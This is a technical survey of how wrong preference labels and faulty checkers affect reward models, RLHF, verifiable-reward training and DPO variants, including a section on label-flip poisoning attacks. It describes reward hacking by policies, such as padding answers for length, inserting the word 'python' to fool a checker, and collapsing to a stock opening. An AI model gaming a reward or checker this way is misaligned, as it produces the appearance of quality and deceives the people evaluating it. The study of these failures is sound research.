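Suppose annotators compare three answers to the question of how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk: "About ten minutes", the same answer followed by four paragraphs on the history of eggs, and "About two minutes". They compare every pair equally often. When they make no mistakes, they always prefer the short correct answer to the padded one, and the padded one to the wrong one.

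Now let 20% of the labels be wrong, in two different ways. In the first case, slips of the mouse flip 20% of the labels on every pair. In the second, annotators always reject the two-minute answer, but 60% of them choose the padded answer over the short one because it looks thorough. Only one pair in three is affected, so the overall noise rate is again 20%. The table shows the average share of comparisons that each answer wins:

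| Answer | Correct labels | Random errors | Taste for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Padded and correct | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong | 0% | 20% | 0% |

A reward model trained on these labels ranks answers by the average described earlier. Random errors bring the scores closer together but don't change their order, and Nishimori and colleagues show that keeping the true order is enough for the policy to improve. The annotators' preference for length, however, makes the model rank the padded answer first, and collecting more labels from the same annotators would only reinforce this mistake.

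The damage can also spread to prompts that have nothing to do with eggs. A reward model learns features rather than a separate score for each answer, so if longer answers win often enough, it may score long answers higher on every prompt, including answers longer than any that an annotator saw. Reinforcement learning samples many answers from the policy and makes the high-scoring ones more probable, so the policy would soon learn to give longer answers. Random labelling errors don't have this effect, because no feature of an answer predicts them.

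Random errors still have a cost when data are limited. They leave some scores a little too high and others too low, and a policy that looks for high scores finds more of the former. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, then

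expected true score = reward model's score × V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of the true scores and N that of the noise. If N is a third of V, answers that the reward model scores at 4 are really worth 3 on average, and those it scores at 8 are worth 6. The policy gains less than it appears to, but a higher score still means a better answer. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain why answers sometimes get worse as their scores rise.

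Reward models tolerate random errors well when there are enough labels to average over. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 75.7% accuracy on RewardBench after random labels replaced half of its training labels. When all the labels were random, accuracy was 53.2%, close to guessing.

### Overoptimisation, with and without wrong labels

Overoptimisation means that the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. To measure it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on most of these pairs. They then optimised against the smaller models using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in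 which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the curve followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The number α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, d(α − β log d). Gao, Schulman and Hilton had proposed the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

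Every label in these experiments matched the gold model's preferences, so overoptimisation can happen without label noise. A small reward model trained on limited data scores some responses wrongly even when its labels are correct. Larger reward models and more labels reduced overoptimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs learned almost nothing.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with open models and deliberately mislabelled 25% of the pairs, because human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of pairs. That rate may be too high, since two annotators who each mislabel about 15% of pairs, independently of each other, would disagree on about 25%. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and most of the reward models only 44 million.

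They trained five reward models on the same data, with different random starting points and orders of examples, and combined their scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose three reward models score one answer at 5, 1 and 1, and all three score another at 2. The average favours the first answer (2.3 against 2), although its advantage comes from a single high score that may be a fluke. The lowest score favours the second (2 against 1).

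In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% when the labels had no added noise, and by up to about 75% when they did. With noisy labels, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but the other two ways of combining them did not. In reinforcement learning, those two methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the reference model to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced the final quality.

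Coste and colleagues also found that the five models disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy. This makes sense if each network turns random errors into a different set of wrong scores. It suggests a limit to the method that the experiment did not test. If annotators share a preference for longer answers, all five models will learn it and agree with one another, so neither using the lowest score nor penalising disagreement will help.

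Length is still a weak point in newer systems. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same kind of policy with reward models of different sizes. The policy raised its scores by writing longer answers when trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, but length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model also led to better results on a test of general helpfulness that adjusts for style. The experiments did not vary the labels, so they don't show how much of the smaller model's weakness came from annotators.

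### "Secrets of RLHF, Part II"

Wang and colleagues followed suspected labelling errors from the preference pairs to the reward model and then to the policy. They used HH-RLHF and 7-billion-parameter models based on Llama 2. They first trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the result over the ten models to get what they call the preference strength.

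The preference strength was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the reward models preferred the rejected answer even though they had trained on these labels. The pair in which "That's a tough one" was chosen over sensible advice on studying had a strength of −5.86. The pair of nearly identical questions about a running routine had a strength of 0.003. A refusal to give out a singer's home address, paired with an answer that gave it, had a strength of 9.16.

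To check whether low strength indicates a wrong label, the researchers had GPT-4 label the held-out pairs, which they had sorted by strength into groups of 500. They also divided the training pairs into ten groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each group alone:

| Preference strength | Original label agrees with GPT-4 | Reward model trained only on such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.4% | Less accurate than guessing |
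| Near zero | 54.4% | About as accurate as guessing |
| Highest | 95.6% | Accurate, but not the best group |

(The middle column covers the single lowest and highest groups of 500.) Reward models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in these groups and trained again, accuracy improved, which supports their view that most of these labels were wrong.

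This doesn't mean that 25% of HH-RLHF is mislabelled. The 16.4% agreement applies only to the 500 most extreme of about 17,000 held-out pairs (3%), and pairs with a strength just below zero are probably close to ties. A negative strength also shows only that a label contradicts the general pattern. This may happen because the labeller sincerely holds a minority preference, or because the dataset mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness.

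Pan and colleagues' estimates for several datasets need similar caution. Their software, based on confident learning, flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. A classifier that can't predict the labels at all would disagree with about half of them if both labels are equally common, so the figure for SHP may mostly reflect unpredictable labels.

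Wang and colleagues compared several ways of using the preference strength when training a reward model:

- Flipping reverses the labels that are probably wrong.
- Soft labels replace certainty with a probability, such as 90%, so that widening the score gap without limit no longer lowers the loss.
- A margin asks for a larger score gap on pairs with a high preference strength than on close ones.

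They tested flipping labels alone, adding a margin alone, flipping labels with a margin, and using a margin with soft labels for the pairs with negative strength. On the original held-out labels, ordinary training and the margin alone were most accurate, peaking after about 4,500 training steps. On GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label, the accuracy of these two methods fluctuated a lot, while the three methods that flipped or softened labels were stable and did better overall. A developer using the original held-out labels to choose a reward model would therefore have picked one that had learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

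Soft labels also helped on the pairs with the highest strength, which are probably labelled correctly. The training loss on these pairs quickly fell to zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose, because the reward model had learned superficial patterns. Making the labels less certain slowed this overfitting. Correcting errors therefore explains only part of the benefit of soft labels.

Finally, Wang and colleagues trained policies against the reward models without penalising them for moving away from the reference model. The policy's distance from the reference model rose sharply and erratically late in training with ordinary training or the margin alone, but rose steadily with the other three methods. When GPT-4 compared the final answers, all four methods clearly beat ordinary training on harmful prompts, with a smaller gain on ordinary requests. In one example, a homeless user wrote about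 wanting to live in a Walmart. The policy from ordinary training replied only that it was an AI and could not help, while the one trained with soft labels and a margin suggested local organisations that provide shelter.

The evaluation used only 100 prompts of each kind, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it was not very rigorous. GPT-4 both supplied the labels for checking the reward models and judged the final answers, so any bias it has could affect both steps. However, it agreed with human judges on 91% of the final comparisons, almost as often as they agreed with one another (93%). The study is good evidence that suspected labelling errors can destabilise reinforcement learning, but it doesn't measure precisely how much better the answers become without them.

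### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

A more accurate reward model usually leads to better answers when the differences in accuracy are large. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same pairs but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. Policies trained with equally accurate reward models could still differ considerably in quality.

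Among good reward models, accuracy is a much weaker predictor of the final policy's quality. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy on three benchmarks and policy quality. On one of these benchmarks, all the reward models scored between 73% and 76%, and a correlation is usually low when one of the quantities hardly varies. On the same benchmark, a score that also checks whether the reward model gives sound reasons for its choice had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality. *It Takes Two* (2024) found that gains in reward model accuracy improved the policy up to a point, then made no difference.

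Some experiments found that the most accurate reward model did not produce the best language model. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models in tests of relevance, factuality and completeness. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) examines how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the policy's own answers. If it gives them all nearly the same score, the policy learns slowly even when the ranking is perfect. Training with the reward model that had the widest spread raised that model's scores the most, but the model was too inaccurate to improve the answers as much.

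*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why some wrong scores have little effect. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the push towards or away from an answer is its current probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the policy's average score. A wrong score therefore has little effect if the policy almost never writes the answer, or if the score is still below average and the answer isn't actually one of the best.

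Some errors can even help. Suppose a policy writes a bad answer 35% of the time, a mediocre one 60% of the time and an excellent one 5% of the time, with true scores of 0, 0.5 and 1:

| Answer | Probability | Push with correct scores | Push if the mediocre answer wrongly scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 35% | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Mediocre | 60% | +0.09 | −0.03 |
| Excellent | 5% | +0.03 | +0.05 |

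With correct scores, the mediocre answer gains most because it is common, and training can get stuck on it for a long time. With the wrong score, only the excellent answer gains. Shang and colleagues used this idea to weight a reward model's mistakes by how much harm they were expected to do. The weighted accuracy usually predicted the policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

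None of this makes wrong labels desirable, because annotators' mistakes don't fall selectively on mediocre answers. But it does mean that a developer can't judge the damage from the reward model's accuracy alone. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that accuracy on the highest-ranked answers was particularly informative for reinforcement learning, presumably because the policy moves towards such answers as it trains. A bias towards long answers that affects few pairs in a test set could therefore matter more than many errors on poor answers.

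### Wrong answer keys and faulty checkers

Developers often don't need a reward model for mathematics and programming. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the policy's answer with an answer key or runs its code on a set of tests. The policy makes several attempts at each question, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more probable. The answer key may still be wrong, or the checker may reject right answers or accept wrong ones.

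Studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much this matters. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) conclude that random checker errors mainly slow learning down. What counts in their analysis is

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

If both error rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor as in classification with uniform noise. When J is positive, the policy eventually becomes as good as one trained with a perfect checker. When J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and when J is negative, it gets worse. Experiments with a small model on programming tasks confirmed that learning reverses when J falls below zero.

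Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They found that 16.4% of the answers in a supposedly "100% wrong" answer key were in fact right, for instance because they were written in a different format. Earlier researchers had reported that a model improved almost as much with this key as with a correct one. After Zhu and Kang removed the right answers, training on the wrong key gave an accuracy 9 points lower on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, than training on a correct key, and no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box.

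They also corrected 600 examples from a real dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries. Of these, 62% contained errors, and training on the uncorrected version reduced accuracy by 5–12%.

The main difference between the two studies is the kind of error. Rad and colleagues' random errors were unrelated to the content of an answer, so they partly cancelled out over many attempts. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were mistakes the model itself had made. The model was rewarded whenever it repeated one, and more attempts could not cancel the error out.

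Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, make a related distinction between "active" wrong keys, whose answers the model can produce, and "inactive" ones, whose answers it can't. With an inactive key, every attempt gets zero, so the policy learns nothing from the question, including the wrong answer. Losing this data can still limit improvement when questions are scarce. With only 800 questions, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.8% before training to 44.5% with 10% inactive keys, but only to 36.1% with 50%.

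The greatest danger is a checker error that the policy can learn to trigger. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one experiment they describe, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The policy learned to use the word, and the share of problems it actually solved fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it. In another study, a language model that served as the checker tended to approve answers with a stock opening, and eventually 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of just "Thought Process:".

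The table compares the different kinds of error. The rows come from different models and tests, so the sizes of the effects are only roughly comparable:

| Error | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Random: rewards reversed for 40% of questions | 72.0% on MATH-500 | 75.9% without errors |
| 50% of keys wrong, with answers the model can't produce | 36.1% on six benchmarks | 44.5% with 10% wrong |
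| All keys wrong, with the model's own mistakes | 9 points lower on MATH-500 | Correct keys |
| Checker accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% on arithmetic tasks | 85.6% without errors |

Training time explains some of the remaining disagreement. Rad and colleagues' theory assumes that training continues for as long as necessary. In practice developers stop earlier, and they often add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which can prevent a policy trained with a noisy checker from ever matching one trained with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments, policies at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of right programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 for a perfect checker.

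The harm from wrong labels also depends on the model. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, though a Qwen model tolerated 40%. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. One of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, so it had probably seen many of them before. Such a model can improve on this test even with useless rewards, so its results may understate the harm from wrong keys. Zhu and Kang used the same model but also found losses of 8.5 to 10 points on two sets of competition problems, some of which appeared after the model's last update.

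## Can the loss function allow for a known share of wrong preferences?

If a developer knows that about 20% of the preference labels are wrong, but not which ones, the simplest response is to change the loss in the same way for every pair. Two popular versions of DPO do this, but they change the gradient in opposite directions.

### Smoothing the labels or removing the bias

Let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the DPO loss of a recorded pair with margin m. If the two answers swapped places, the loss would be ℓ(−m). Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two as if each label were right with probability 1 − ε:

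cDPO loss = (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead. Their robust DPO (rDPO) is the unbiased correction from classification applied to preference pairs, so its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the correct label:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Both gradients point in the same direction as DPO's and differ only in the weight. DPO's weight is σ(−m), cDPO's is σ(−m) − ε, and rDPO's is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 20% the weights are:

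| Margin m | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

The cDPO loss pushes the margin up only until it reaches log 4, about 1.39, and pushes it back down beyond that. A single vote therefore can't make a policy ever more certain, even if the policy memorises it.

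Smoothing has a drawback when many similar pairs share the same correct answer, because it shrinks the margin further than the flipped labels already do. If 20% of the labels are flipped, DPO settles at a probability of 80% for the better answer, as before, but cDPO settles at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, a margin of only 0.75. Plain DPO would settle at the same probability if 32% of the labels were flipped.

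With rDPO, the weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is one third here. For large margins the loss drops by about a third for every unit that m rises, so it has no lower bound. It also pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction on each flipped pair. But the errors cancel across a group. If 80 similar pairs are labelled correctly and 20 are flipped, and the policy favours the better answer by M, the net push is

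80 (σ(−M) + ⅓) − 20 (σ(M) + ⅓) = 100 σ(−M),

which is what 100 correct labels would produce under DPO.

This cancellation requires pairs that share features. A policy that can fit each pair separately can keep lowering the rDPO loss by growing more confident in every label, right or wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their proof by limiting the size of the policy's parameters. They show that, for a simple class of policies and a starting model that covers the relevant features, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels, the same factor as in classification. The corrected loss also has high variance. By their formula, its standard deviation for one pair is 0.67 times the size of the margin at 20% noise and 2.4 times at 40%.

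A third, less discussed option is to use the negative logarithm of the recorded label's probability, allowing for flips, as the loss. That probability is (1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m). This is the counterpart of forward correction. At ε = 20%, each pair's loss lies between 0.22 and 1.61, so no single pair can dominate the total. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the average loss differs from the clean DPO loss, but with enough data it is still lowest at the right margin, provided that ε is right. In simulations with random flips in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, a method of this kind had a slightly smaller relative error than rDPO (0.385 against 0.406).

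### What happens when the noise rate is misjudged

Suppose the developer assumes a noise rate of a. When there are plenty of votes, rDPO divides the better answer's lead over 50% by 1 − 2a, and cDPO multiplies it by 1 − 2a. The table shows the fitted margins when the true noise rate is 20%:

| Assumed rate | rDPO, true margin 1 | rDPO, true margin 2 | cDPO, true margin 1 | cDPO, true margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
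| 0% (plain DPO) | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 1.30 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 1.71 | No limit | 0.22 | 0.37 |

For rDPO, overestimating the share of wrong preferences is worse than underestimating it. An estimate of 10% still removes part of the bias, while an estimate of 30% makes the margin of a fairly clear pair grow without limit. With cDPO, the margin moves further from its true value as the assumed rate rises, and it is off even when that rate is correct. In all these cases the better answer keeps a positive margin, so a test of pairwise accuracy could miss the problem.

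Correcting clean labels also increases error. In the simulations from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, DPO had a relative error of 0.162 when no labels were flipped, and rDPO had an error of 0.445.

### Does IPO limit the influence of a wrong pair?

IPO needs no estimate of the noise rate. It replaces the logistic loss with (m − ½)², so the target for the margin m is ½ for every recorded preference. This stops a single label from making the model more and more certain without limit, as it can under DPO.

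IPO's limit on the margin does not limit the gradient, so it does not guarantee that a wrong pair does only limited harm. The push from a pair is proportional to 1 − 2m. A flipped pair at m = −2 pushes five times as hard as it did at the start of training, and one at m = −4 pushes nine times as hard. DPO's push never exceeds twice its starting value. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) compared five losses, including DPO, cDPO and rDPO, and classed only IPO as having unbounded influence.

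In practice IPO holds most margins near ½. A typical flipped pair therefore probably sits near −½, where its push is only twice the starting value. The danger comes from unusual pairs, such as those with very long answers, because their margins can be very large.

IPO handles uniform noise neatly. The fitted margin is an average of the targets, so if the better answer should win every vote and 20% of labels are flipped, the margin is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Every other margin shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, so the ratios between margins stay the same, which they don't under DPO. Applying the rDPO correction to IPO only raises the target from 0.5 to 0.83, which a developer can also do by reducing β to 60% of its value.

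### Losses that discount strong disagreement

Fujisawa and colleagues set a stricter standard than bounded influence. They call a loss robust only if a flipped pair's influence falls to zero as the policy becomes certain that the label is wrong. Statisticians call such losses "redescending". Their own method, Hölder-DPO, minimises the average of

γ σ(m)^(1+γ) − (1 + γ) σ(m)^γ,

where γ is a positive number that they usually set to 2. Differentiating this gives a push proportional to σ(m)^γ σ(−m)². The first factor is close to zero for a pair that the policy strongly contradicts, and the second for a pair that it has already learned.

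Dr. DPO takes its name from distributionally robust optimisation, which normally prepares a model for the worst plausible reweighting of its training data. Giving the most weight to the pairs with the highest loss would be dangerous here, because many of them are flipped. The loss that Fujisawa and colleagues give for Dr. DPO does the reverse:

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log( average of σ(m)^(1/β′) )

The number β′ is separate from DPO's β. A very large β′ gives ordinary DPO, while a small one shifts weight away from pairs that contradict the policy.

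The table compares how hard a single pair pushes, relative to its push at the start of training. Negative numbers mean that the push has reversed:

| Margin m | DPO | IPO | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.96 | 9 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −3 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −7 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

The Dr. DPO column omits a scaling factor that is the same for every pair in a batch. Fujisawa and colleagues state that Dr. DPO is not redescending and that its influence levels off above zero. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, because σ(m)^(1/β′) approaches zero for a strongly contradicted pair. The two methods seem to differ only in degree.

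Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 is also closely related to Nishimori and colleagues' SymPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric loss whose minimum doesn't move under uniform flips. One such loss is the sigmoid loss, σ(−m), and minimising its average is equivalent to maximising the average of σ(m). Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 maximises the logarithm of that average over a whole dataset, and taking the logarithm doesn't move the maximum.

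Symmetric losses can't recover how much better one answer is than another. With the sigmoid loss, the best margin is infinite for any pair in which one answer wins more than half the votes, whether the split is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. Nishimori and colleagues therefore prove only that the learned rewards put the answers in the right order. This is enough for the policy to improve, because probability then moves from worse answers to better ones.

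For example, suppose three answers start out equally likely and have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, but their learned rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the policy produces them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time, and the average true reward rises from 3.7 to 6.9. The proof doesn't establish the size of the improvement. It also assumes that the better answer wins more than half of the votes when they are recorded correctly, and that it keeps this majority after noise is added. This assumption can fail when voters share a preference for long answers.

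A loss that discounts disagreement can also discount correct labels, because it treats a flipped pair just like a correct pair that the policy has badly misunderstood. All margins start at zero, so which pairs lose their influence depends on early training. If most labels for some kind of pair are wrong, the policy learns the error first, and the loss then discounts the correct labels. The flat region of the sigmoid loss, which hampered image classifiers, may matter less in DPO because every pair starts at zero margin, where the gradient is largest.

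### Do corrected losses beat plain DPO?

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* has the clearest test of cDPO and rDPO. It gave both methods the true flip rate, a favour that no real dataset does. This is the Qwen2.5 experiment described earlier, in which a reward model compares each policy's answers with those of a policy trained by DPO on unflipped labels. The first row repeats the win rates for plain DPO:

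| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |

rDPO made up most of the loss at 10% flips but only about a third of it at 30%. This fits the simulations described earlier, in which the correction restored only the size of the margins. Since a smaller β also lets a policy move further from its starting point, a fair comparison would tune β separately for DPO and rDPO.

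cDPO did worse than plain DPO at every noise rate. The calculation above predicts this well. At 20% flips, smoothing should make training behave as if 32% were flipped, and cDPO's win rate of 36.6% is indeed close to plain DPO's 34.5% at 30% flips.

cDPO also disappointed on unmodified UltraFeedback labels. In the tests of *PLC-DPO*, Cho and colleagues compared it with DPO on three models and seven sets of prompts, and it won more than half of the comparisons in only 3 of the 21 combinations. These were single runs, but the pattern is consistent. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* suggests a further reason. In a simulated choice among 100 actions, cDPO matched the training data so faithfully that its most probable action had a low reward, while DPO moved towards actions with high rewards. An accurate estimate of how often people prefer an answer doesn't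 by itself make a model choose good answers.

Smoothing may be more useful for a separate reward model. In their 2024 experiments, Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the source of the correct labels, and flipped 40% of the training pairs. The table shows the average sentiment score, where 1 is fully positive:

| Route | Clean labels | No correction | Smoothed labels | Unbiased correction |
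|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

IPO scored 0.82 in the same test, below plain DPO. So a finite target margin gave no protection here.

rDPO's apparently complete recovery has not held up. Fujisawa and colleagues repeated nearly the same task and reported that Hölder-DPO beat rDPO, but at 40% flips Hölder-DPO itself scored only 0.94 with its usual setting. Their rDPO must therefore have scored less than the 0.99 in the original paper. They trained for three passes through the data, against about 1.6 in the original, and longer training gives a loss without a lower bound more opportunity to do harm. Other differences in the settings could also explain the gap.

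In a test on larger models, rDPO did no better than DPO. Fujisawa and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter and a 12-billion-parameter model on OASST1, a collection of conversations in 35 languages, with 40% of the preferences flipped. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset:

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
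| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The difference between DPO and rDPO is too small to mean much without error bars. Dr. DPO's gain of about two points is also modest, and Cho and colleagues found no consistent gain for it. Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, Dr. DPO won an average of 50.3% of comparisons with DPO. When they flipped labels for Qwen2.5 1.5B, Dr. DPO's win rate against DPO on unflipped labels fell from 51% at 5% flips to 34% at 30%. Plain DPO ended at about the same level in the table above, though with different prompts and training time.

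Hölder-DPO has the best results of the losses in this section, but they come mainly from its inventors. The evidence for SymPO also comes mainly from the people who proposed it. In the published version of their paper, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe SymPO's performance at high noise as competitive with or better than that of existing robust methods.

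### Estimating the noise rate

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing several values on held-out data. For HH-RLHF they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 10% gave the most accurate predictions. This is a reasonable way to tune a method, but it measures noise poorly because changing ε mainly alters the size of the margins and so has little effect on accuracy.

Hölder-DPO estimates the noise rate from the trained policy's own confidence. With γ = 2, the estimate works out as

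ε̂ = 1 − (average of σ) × (average of σ²) / (average of σ³),

where σ is the probability that the policy gives to each recorded preference. If this is 1 for 80% of the pairs and 0 for the rest, all three averages are 0.8 and the estimate is 20%, as it should be. But suppose every label is correct, half the pairs are clear (σ = 0.9) and half are close (σ = 0.6). The estimate is then 7%, although nothing is wrong. The method assumes that the policy gives flipped labels almost no probability, so close comparisons violate its main assumption.

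On the film reviews, the estimate was accurate up to a noise rate of 20% and then levelled off. When 40% of the labels were flipped, the estimate was 24% with γ = 2, 41% with γ = 6 and 44% with γ = 8. A developer who doesn't know the noise rate can't tell which value of γ gives the most accurate estimate. The estimates were nearly perfect on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, but GPT-4 had written many of the chosen answers in that dataset, so a flipped pair may have been easy to recognise by its style.

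For the original HH-RLHF, Hölder-DPO estimates about 25% noise, well above the 10% that worked best for rDPO. Neither figure establishes how many labels are wrong. A more direct method, as with AI annotators, is to have careful people check a random sample. If 40 of 200 labels are wrong, the noise rate is 20%, give or take about 6 points. This rate is an average, but all these corrections apply it to easy and difficult pairs alike.

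### Flips chosen by an attacker

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who flips at most K pairs to steer the policy towards a chosen target. Random flips weaken the correct signal, but otherwise they push in unrelated directions and partly cancel. An attacker can choose flips that push in the same direction. If each flip adds a push of size 1, 50 pushes in unrelated directions add up to about 7 (the square root of 50), while 50 in the same direction add up to 50. rDPO's correction for wrong labels works only if the flips are random, so knowing that an attacker flipped 1% of the labels doesn't help it.

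Yang and colleagues base their defence on a property of log-linear policies, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt. Flipping a pair's label changes its gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the policy has learned so far. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each flip could do, without knowing which labels are wrong. Their Trim-K method removes the K pairs whose flips could do the most damage, while Soft-Trim-K gives those pairs less weight.

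The pairs that could do the most damage are also those whose answers differ most, and they may be among the most informative. Removing them biases training even if nobody has attacked the data. Yang and colleagues include this bias in their guarantee, which is substantially weaker as a result. Suppose β is 1, the attacker can flip 500 of 10,000 pairs, the 500 most dangerous pairs have an impact of 2 each, and the next most dangerous has an impact of 1. Without any defence, the attacker can shift the average gradient by at most 500 × 2 / 10,000 = 0.1. With trimming, the remaining flips can shift it by at most 0.05, but the general limit on the bias from trimming is 0.15.

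The general guarantee for Trim-K is never tighter than the limit for plain DPO, since it includes that limit as one of its terms. The case for trimming is therefore that the actual bias can be much smaller than its limit, though whether it is depends on the data. In experiments on three preference datasets, trimming helped most when the attacker concentrated on the high-impact pairs. The developer also has to guess K, and the exact calculation doesn't apply to a language model whose features change during training.

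## Can individual wrong preferences be found and then removed or reversed?

Most corrected losses assume that every pair is equally likely to be wrong. If developers knew which pairs were wrong, they could remove them, or swap the two answers to gain correct examples. Swapping is riskier, because it turns every mistakenly flagged pair into a wrong one.

### What makes a pair suspect

Researchers look for wrong pairs with several signals, and each has blind spots:

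| Signal | A pair is suspect if | What the signal misses |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own margin | The margin is clearly negative | Errors that the policy has already learned |
| Perplexity | The chosen answer surprises a language model more than the rejected one | Fluent but false answers |
| Features of the pair | Annotators often mislabel pairs of this length or difficulty | Slips that have nothing to do with these features |
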